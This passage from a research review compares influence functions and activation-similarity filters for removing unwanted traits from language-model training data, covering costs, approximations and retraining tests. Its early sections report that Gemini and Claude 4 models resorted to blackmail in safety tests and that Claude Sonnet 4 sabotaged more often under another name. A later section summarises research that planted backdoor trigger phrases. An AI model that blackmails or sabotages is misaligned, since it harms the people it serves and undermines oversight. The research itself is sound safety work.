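| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no fine-tuning data can remove it | Ruled out, because OLMo's answers largely removed it |

Blackmail was easier to induce than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers on 89 safety prompts, under 1 per cent of the data, increased blackmail. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that many parts of its data can pass that tendency on. The reason OLMo doesn't blackmail is probably that it fails to notice the opportunity, which could make its answers look safer than they are. But Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the models trained on other answers, and it blackmailed less when it did.

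### When the cause is missing data

There may sometimes be no harmful data to delete. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a similar test. They considered whether the safety training or the rest of the training had encouraged it, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no examples of an assistant using tools to act on its own. They believe that, in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in its pretraining data tend to. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

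Adding well-behaved examples reduced misalignment much more when more of them explained the assistant's reasons. Researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and used a judge to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these cut misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers instead prompted the assistant to bring its values into its answers, so that more of the transcripts explained why it behaved well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets would pass a filter for bad behaviour, so such a filter can't detect the difference that mattered most.

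Anthropic's explanation differs from that of Google DeepMind, which traces blackmail in Gemini to answers present in the data. Both companies could be right about their own models. In either case, deleting the worst examples does not give the model a good example to follow.

### Comparing filters on behaviours like these

A removal test can rank filters only if some deletion of the chosen size would reduce the behaviour more than random removal does. If any 5,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to bring out an assistant character fully, no filter that deletes a quarter of them can reduce that behaviour. Even a filter using perfect influence estimates would do no better than random removal, because every example would correctly score about zero. Google DeepMind similarly argues that methods that predict the effect of removing a little data suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, not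 behaviours that any large enough subset can cause.

Six of Rosser and Lee's seven behaviours therefore provide little evidence about whether EK-FAC is better than a probe. Averaging over all seven would make the four filters look almost equally bad, even though only refusal was a fair test of the differences between them. The probe and the judge did better than the other two on refusal, but this result covers only one behaviour in one small model.

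Filters can also do no better than random removal because they all missed a small set of examples that cause the behaviour. In the risky-finance test, deleting the harmful examples by their labels showed that a good enough filter could remove the trait. Ordinary data has no such labels, but training on a subset that should contain no examples of the behaviour is a partial substitute. If the behaviour still appears, as presenting both sides did after training on code, deleting the visible examples is unlikely to remove it. If it doesn't appear, as with refusal, something in the rest of the data matters and the filters are worth comparing.

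This check needs one extra training run and no scores, so it makes sense to do it before computing any gradients. Xiao and Aranguri, whose filters did reduce harm in OLMo 2, leave open whether their method extends from preference training to supervised fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee's activation shift, a variant of that method, failed to remove most of these behaviours, but no other filter could remove them either, so this result doesn't answer the question.

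## Cost and reliability of influence estimates at scale

The compute needed to rank a dataset's examples for filtering depends largely on whether the method requires gradients.

### Measured costs

Kowal and colleagues timed their four methods on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset. The last column extends their rates to 378,341 examples, the size of OLMo 2's preference dataset:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for 378,341 examples at the same rate |
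|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 6 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 15 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 123 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 122 hours |

The times for the last two methods leave out the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation and memory in a large model.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the real OLMo 2 dataset with their trait vector in 36 hours on a consumer graphics card, at a cost of about $10. On an H100, an Nvidia processor for data centres, the same ranking would take 12 hours and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the language-model judge cost $500.

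The two sets of figures are close partly by coincidence. A preference pair has two answers, so computing the vector means processing twice as many answers per example, which could explain 12 hours instead of 6. LESS computes gradients at several checkpoints and ignores curvature, whereas the influence function uses one checkpoint and corrects for curvature. The texts differ in length, and the hardware probably differed too. Some of the 1,161 seconds may have been spent on the query gradient, which takes the same time regardless of dataset size.

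Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model forwards, so much of the twentyfold gap between gradients and activations must come from the implementation. Kowal and colleagues computed gradients one example at a time, which uses a processor inefficiently. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library for influence estimates whose version of EK-FAC was about ten times as fast as another library's, with nearly the same accuracy.

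### Costs that recur and costs that don't

A developer checking for several traits can reuse some of the work. A vector filter can store each example's average activation, which is a few thousand numbers, and then score a new trait with one dot product per example. LESS can reuse its shortened gradients in the same way.

Full gradients are too large to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for OLMo 2's preference data would take 5.3 million gigabytes. An influence function that uses full gradients must therefore recompute them for each new set of queries, although it can reuse the curvature, which Kowal and colleagues save to disk for this purpose. A language-model judge must also reread the whole dataset for each new trait, unless the developer asked about several traits at once.

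The published prices also leave out the cost of building the trait vector. Xiao and Aranguri describe sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the added instruction, from two versions of the model. That makes 3.2 million answers for a judge to rate. Their text-based filter rated about 757,000 answers for $500, so rating the vector's answers at the same price would cost about $2,100. They fairly claim only that the vector is cheaper "once trained", but a developer with one fault to fix might spend less by using the judge alone. LESS used the same 150 selected prompts, so the comparison between LESS and the vector still holds. A vector for a common trait, built from a few dozen questions, would cost much less.

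Retraining can take more compute than any of the rankings. Xiao and Aranguri's results come from about 40 retrained models, and they studied only one fault because each test needed a full run of preference training. In direct preference optimization, each answer needs a gradient and a forward pass through a frozen copy of the model, which is about four times the arithmetic of the vector filter. If the 12-hour figure is a fair guide to the time forward passes take, each run would take around 50 H100-hours and all 40 around 2,000. A developer who trusts a filter can retrain once, but needs at least one more run to find out whether it beat random removal.

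### Shortcuts and their effect on accuracy

Every influence estimate for a large language model uses approximations to reduce computation. Developers need to know how much each approximation changes the ranking of training examples, because saving computation doesn't help if the filter then deletes the wrong ones.

**Measuring curvature on a sample.** Kowal and colleagues estimate curvature from a sample of 5,000 examples, which leaves errors that damping has to limit. A suitable amount of damping depends on the scale of the curvature, which can differ between layers. Kowal and colleagues use a damping value of 0.001 for every layer, whereas *dattri-LLM* uses a tenth of each layer's average curvature.

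**Skipping layers.** Kowal and colleagues compared scores from all the layers with scores from every second layer, every third and so on. Even with one layer in five or six, the correlation with the full scores stayed above 0.9 on most datasets, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on the medical and maths data. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the top fifths of the two rankings share about three-quarters of their examples at a correlation of 0.9 and about half at 0.65. Kowal and colleagues kept every attention layer for their main results.

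Computing influence from adapter weights alone is accurate enough when the developer trains only an adapter. However, OLMo 2's preference training changed all the parameters, while LESS took its gradients from an adapter trained on 5 per cent of the data, so its scores describe a different model from the one that full training produced. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted 3,000 or 12,000 pairs, choosing them by LESS score still beat random removal by several percentage points.

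LESS uses random projection to shrink each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which adds a random error of about 0.01 to the cosine similarity between two gradients. This error has little effect on the ranking if the similarities range from 0 to 0.5, but it makes the ranking unreliable if most of them lie within 0.01 of each other.

*dattri-LLM* tested a related EK-FAC shortcut, which shrinks each layer's gradient to a 64 × 64 matrix. The library's benchmark compares the scores with a leave-one-out reference, which measures the effect of training without particular examples. On OLMo 3 7B, the shortcut appears to have cut the running time by a factor of 27 but lowered agreement with the reference from 0.40 to 0.30. In two smaller set-ups, agreement changed little. A shortcut that works on a small model may therefore be less accurate on a large one.

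**Lower precision and smaller models.** In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimate that scoring one billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on an H100. Batching gradients and storing numbers at half the usual precision made the work about 2.5 times as fast, with negligible loss of precision. Switching to a 160-million-parameter model cut the time to 7.5 hours.

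The small model worked well as a stand-in. When Coalson and colleagues trained each of their models using the others' scores, the rate of toxic output stayed within 4.5 percentage points of the rate with the model's own scores. These models shared the same training data and tokenizer. Scores transferred less reliably between model families when Paulo and colleagues ranked bad advice.

Comparing a shortcut with the full calculation shows only whether the two agree. If the full calculation predicts the effects of retraining poorly, a shortcut that closely matches it will too.

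### What influence functions estimate in an unfinished network

Neural networks seldom meet the assumptions of the classical derivation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the original formula's poor performance in practice to this.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the predictions go wrong. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining into five parts:

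- **The starting point.** Retraining starts from the original parameters, but the influence formula describes a small move away from the finished model. A network can have many good solutions, and the two routes may lead to different ones.
- **Damping.** Adding damping is equivalent to penalising movement away from the current parameters, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
- **Unfinished training.** If the model has not reached a minimum, continuing to train it without an example changes the model mostly because it has trained for longer.
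- **The straight line.** The formula extends the slope at the current model to a complete deletion.
- **The inverse Hessian.** Programs calculate it only approximately.

In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the difference. The other two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. They concluded that influence functions estimate a different quantity fairly accurately, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF).

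The PBRF asks what parameters would result from reducing the weight of an example z while keeping the model close to its present state. If θₛ are the current parameters and ε is the weight removed, the answer is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term measures how much the model's outputs on the training data have changed. For a language model, minimising it amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the real next tokens. The second term makes the model worse at z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters, with λ as the damping. At ε = 0 the current model is already the best solution, even if its training stopped early, so unfinished training is no longer a problem.

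Grosse and colleagues adopt this interpretation for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further and describes the damped score as the exact influence for the PBRF. That is true of the slope at ε = 0, but predicting the effect of deleting an example still requires linear extrapolation from that slope.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They then compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under three procedures:

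| Network | Correlation with retraining from the original start | Correlation with further training of the finished model | Correlation with the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions matched the PBRF closely but barely predicted the results of retraining. With only 20 deletions, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so most of the correlations with retraining are consistent with no relationship. Bae and colleagues also trained a two-layer language model, in which unfinished training contributed most to the difference between influence estimates and retraining results.

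These results matter for filtering because a removal test retrains the model from its original starting point. But deleting one random image is a hard test, because the true effect is tiny and irregularities in training can easily hide it. A filter deletes hundreds or thousands of examples chosen for their high scores, which should have a much larger combined effect. Fine-tuning also changes a model less than training from random parameters, so the retrained model may stay closer to the original. Nobody has measured Bae and colleagues' five parts in the fine-tuned models that the removal experiments use.

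The paper's other results suggest that a developer can't remove these errors just by changing settings. More damping reduced the errors from the linear approximation and from estimating the inverse Hessian, but it increased the difference caused by damping. Deleting more data sharply increased the linear approximation error and widened the gap caused by the starting point.

### Adding up influences for a large group

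When a filter deletes everything at the top of an influence ranking, it adds up many single influences, at least implicitly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such sums predict the effect of removing a large group. The experiments used logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups consisted of examples with similar features, some of examples with similar gradients, and others of examples with a large influence on the same test case.

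The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small.

A simple model shows why. Suppose its only parameter is an estimate of the mean of 100 numbers, 80 zeros and 20 ones. The estimate is 0.2. The influence formula predicts that deleting a single one will lower the estimate by 0.008, which adds up to 0.16 for all 20. Deleting all 20 actually lowers it by 0.2, to zero. The formula is off because it uses the curvature of the loss on all 100 numbers, but only 80 remain after the deletion. It underestimates the effect of deleting any group of 20 by the same proportion, so it may still rank those groups correctly.

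Koh and colleagues' proof that the predictions roughly track the actual effects covers only special cases, such as removing several copies of the same example. They also constructed cases in which the predictions don't track the effects. Real datasets seem to have some property that makes the ranking work, but the theory doesn't identify it.

This is encouraging for ranking groups, such as all the answers from one source model. Koh and colleagues also tested natural groups, including the examples each crowd worker wrote for a language dataset. Workers who wrote more examples did not have more influence, so counting examples would have been a poor substitute for estimating each worker's effect.

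But all these models have a convex loss with a single lowest point, which removes the main problems that Bae and colleagues found. The results show that adding up influences needn't ruin a ranking, but the individual influences could still be inaccurate in a language model. A developer also couldn't use a high rank correlation to decide how much data to delete, because that depends on the size of the effect.

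### Poor results on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against influence functions for language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned adapters for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and compared three influence estimates with *RepSim*, which measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of a training text and a query. Two of the influence estimates, DataInf and LiSSA, approximate the inverse Hessian, and the third leaves it out. RepSim resembles a similarity filter but uses a single text instead of a trait vector.

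Their first task was to find 20 answers to harmful requests in a dataset that also contained ordinary instructions. Each query was a harmful answer. The table gives the share of the harmful examples that appeared in the top 20:

| Harmful share of the data | Expected by chance | Llama 2, best influence estimate | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, best influence estimate | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
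| 50% | 50% | 65.5% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 25% | 33.8% | 49.7% | 28.2% | 47.9% |
| 8% | 8% | 14.3% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 16.1% |

The influence estimates were little better than chance. RepSim did much better in most cases, though not with Mistral when harmful data was rare. Li and colleagues say that it identified nearly 100 per cent of the harmful data, but that figure is only how often the highest-ranked example was harmful.

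When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, the influence estimates for Llama put a harmful example first between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. For a query that explained how to commit insider trading, two methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. A few ordinary examples with unusually large gradients may have come first for almost every query, which would explain both this ranking and the below-chance accuracy. Dividing the gradients by their length, as LESS does, might have helped.

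Another task was to match a text to training examples of the same kind. The three datasets covered five emotions, ten ways to transform a sentence, and ten types of arithmetic problem. All the methods did well on arithmetic. On sentence transformations with Llama, the best influence estimate found 24.4 per cent of the matching examples, while RepSim found 98.3 per cent. About 10 per cent would be expected by chance.

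Li and colleagues also planted *backdoors*, phrases that make a model behave harmfully whenever they appear in a prompt. With one trigger phrase, the researchers found roughly three-quarters of the relevant training examples using influence estimates. With five, they found about a quarter or less using influence estimates, but still about 90 per cent using RepSim.

These tasks favour RepSim because they count an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query. This tests similarity, so an influence estimate could fail even if it correctly predicted the effects of training. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training models on the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods' selections worked about equally well for arithmetic. So the influence estimates seem to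 have missed useful data, at least in two of the three datasets.

### Li and colleagues' explanations

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. First, they argue that approximating the inverse Hessian removes most of its effect. In a model with many parameters, the loss has little or no curvature in most directions, and they show that adding damping to the Hessian then makes its inverse resemble the identity matrix. In their experiments, LiSSA and the method without a Hessian produced almost identical results, which fits this claim.

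The curvature correction can matter even when most directions are flat. Suppose the damping is 0.1. The method multiplies the gradient by 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, in a direction with no curvature, and by 1 ÷ 10.1, or about 0.1, in a direction with curvature 10. This changes the relative weight of the two directions by a factor of about 100, however many flat directions there are. Training gradients also lie mostly in the curved directions, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian comes from the same derivatives of the model's outputs. The correction has little effect when damping is large compared with the highest curvature, or when the solver is too crude to find the curved directions. Bae and colleagues cite work showing that LiSSA adds hidden damping when it stops early, which might explain why it made no difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments did not include EK-FAC.

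Their second reason is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. When they scored the data at successive checkpoints, the accuracy of the influence estimates was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. This is good evidence of a practical problem, since a developer may get a different ranking of the data by stopping training a little earlier. The result also fits Bae and colleagues' finding about unfinished training.

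The third reason is that changes in parameters may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 90.71 percentage points with the harmful data and by only 0.24 with the harmless data. This would be a serious objection to a method that measured only distance, but an influence function also accounts for direction, because it multiplies the predicted parameter change by the query gradient. It can therefore predict opposite effects on a behaviour from two changes of equal length.

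Later experiments show that influence functions can work on language models. Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both reduced unwanted traits by deleting examples with high influence. Paulo and colleagues used a contrast query, which has fewer incidental features than a single harmful text. But on Rosser and Lee's financial data, removing the examples EK-FAC selected was barely better than removing random ones, so a better approximation of the Hessian isn't enough to make influence estimates reliable.

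### Scoring tokens instead of documents

Coalson and colleagues had an easier target, toxic language, which appears in the training text itself. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, from scratch on one billion tokens of web pages. They then ranked the training documents with EK-FAC, using the average gradient of many toxic continuations of prompts as the query. Finally, they deleted the top-ranked documents and trained the model again.

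With the standard method, deleting up to 10 per cent of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. A text classifier did better. When Coalson and colleagues substituted clean text for the documents it flagged, the chance of a toxic output fell by 46 per cent, from 0.560 to 0.304, with almost no loss of fluency. However, the classifier had an advantage because it was also used to measure the toxicity of the outputs.

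They trace the failure to two problems. Many documents scored as influential because of punctuation and common words such as "the". Also, a long document can contain one toxic sentence among thousands of harmless tokens, so a single score for the whole document hides that sentence's influence.

Like Paulo and colleagues' method, IF-Guide uses a contrast query, which is the average gradient of toxic continuations minus that of non-toxic ones. It also splits each document's score into one score per token. This requires no new theory, because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

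Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens still didn't work. IF-Guide therefore goes through these steps:

1. Mark the 1 per cent of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Rank each document by how many marked tokens it contains and by the total of their scores, so that a document with one stray high score ranks low.
3. Work down the ranking, selecting the marked tokens and the token on either side of each.
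4. Stop after selecting 2 per cent of all the tokens in the dataset.
5. Train a new model that learns to predict the other tokens as usual but is penalised for giving the selected ones a high probability.

The penalty makes this a stronger intervention than deletion, or than the masking used in TAME. The results for Pythia-1B, with one billion parameters, show the benefit and the cost. The toxicity figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and higher perplexity means worse prediction of ordinary text:

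| Training data | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Documents flagged by the classifier replaced | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity by about nine-tenths, far more than either filter did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the influence scores, because only IF-Guide penalises the model for producing the selected text. Applying the same penalty to the tokens in passages that the classifier flags would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty. Coalson and colleagues say that removing the tokens is not enough.

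IF-Guide also reduces fluency more than Coalson and colleagues' summary suggests. It raised perplexity by 4 per cent in Pythia-160M, 19 per cent in Pythia-1B and 29 per cent in a Llama model of similar size to Pythia-1B. They describe a 21 per cent rise as a significant degradation when it results from deleting half the documents. They attribute IF-Guide's larger increases to the small amount of training data and expect them to shrink with more.

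Applying the same penalty to a model that had already finished training avoided nearly all the damage. The chance of a toxic output fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent. One of the models tested had 2.8 billion parameters and was penalised using scores from a smaller model.

IF-Guide shows that influence functions can find useful signals in ordinary web text after the standard method has failed. However, toxicity is easy to recognise in a short passage. A trait such as sycophancy may depend on how a whole answer relates to the user's question, in which case individual tokens may be less informative.

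### Tests at pretraining scale

Researchers can now compute influence estimates for datasets that are much too large to retrain on repeatedly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar and applied it to models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 160 billion tokens of English web text, divided into 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses and stores the gradient of every passage, then compares each one with the query, without first using keywords to narrow the search.

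The queries were about facts the models had learned, not unwanted traits. Passages that support a particular fact are likely easier to find than the source of a general tendency, because a fact has names and words to match.

The cost of such a method grows in proportion to both model size and dataset size. At IF-Guide's initial rate of 145 hours per billion tokens, scoring 160 billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would take 23,200 H100-hours and cost $58,000 at the price that Xiao and Aranguri use. Using Pythia-160M and the faster program would reduce this to 1,200 hours and $3,000.

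Software is becoming less of an obstacle. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can store gradients on disk and divide the work among many machines. The library includes TrackStar and two methods, SOURCE and MAGIC, that use information from the course of training as well as the finished model. MAGIC replays the training run and calculates how each example affected the query through all the later steps, so it doesn't need to assume that training has reached a minimum.

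Following the whole training run is difficult in a large model. In *dattri-LLM*'s benchmark, MAGIC ran out of processor memory on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. EK-FAC also appeared less accurate in larger set-ups. Its agreement with the leave-one-out reference was about 0.66 in the smallest, 0.43 in the next and 0.40 on OLMo 3 7B. The set-ups differ in more than model size, so size may not be the cause.

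The largest retraining checks in these studies are well below the scale of TrackStar:

| Kind of check | Largest model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or relabelling preference data ranked by gradients (Xiao and Aranguri) | 7 billion parameters | 378,341 pairs |
| Training from scratch after deleting documents ranked by an influence function (Coalson and colleagues) | 160 million parameters | 1 billion tokens |
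| Training from scratch with a penalty on tokens ranked by influence (Coalson and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens |

TrackStar's dataset has 160 times as many tokens as the one Coalson and colleagues used for retraining. No result here shows that deleting the data ranked most influential would remove a trait from a model pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The closest evidence, from Pythia-160M, is discouraging for deleting whole documents and more encouraging for tokens.

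A compromise would be to rank the pretraining data with TrackStar and continue training from a late checkpoint, once with the top-ranked passages and once with random ones. This would take a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining and would test whether the passages can strengthen a trait. It would not show whether the trait would have appeared without them.

### Weaknesses that similarity filters share

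Similarity filters avoid several of these problems. They don't require approximating a Hessian or choosing a damping value, and they don't assume that training has reached a minimum. They can still compare activations for an example that the model has learned well, even though its gradient may be tiny. If the filter is run on the model before fine-tuning, its ranking also doesn't depend on when fine-tuning stops. These differences may explain why RepSim stayed accurate at every checkpoint while the influence estimates did not.

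Influence functions and vector filters also have weaknesses that come from how they score data. A vector filter scores each example separately, without accounting for what a model would still learn from the rest of the dataset if that example were removed. Like influence functions, it therefore can't detect redundancy.

Long documents are also a problem for both methods. Similarity filters usually average activations over all of a document's tokens. If 20 toxic tokens in a document of 2,000 have a projection of 10 onto the trait vector and the rest have a projection of 0, the document's average is only 0.1. A harmless document with a slightly sharp tone throughout could score higher. Scoring each token or passage separately would be a natural remedy, as it was for influence functions, and would add almost no compute because the model already computes an activation for every token.

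IF-Guide's query also shares a weakness with trait vectors, since subtracting the non-toxic gradient keeps any feature that consistently accompanies toxicity.

Similarity filters are also harder to apply to pretraining data, because the usual method for computing a trait vector requires a model that can already act out the trait when instructed. A developer could use an existing model to screen data for a new one, but the scores would describe how the old model represents the text. No one has tested whether those scores predict what a new model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens.

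Errors are also harder to diagnose in a similarity filter than in an influence estimate. A researcher can check an influence estimate by computing the PBRF for a few examples and comparing the two. If they match but a removal test still fails, the problem is the query or the difference between the PBRF and retraining, so a better approximation of the Hessian won't help. A similarity score can only be checked by retraining the model, so after a failed removal test the researcher has much less idea what to change.
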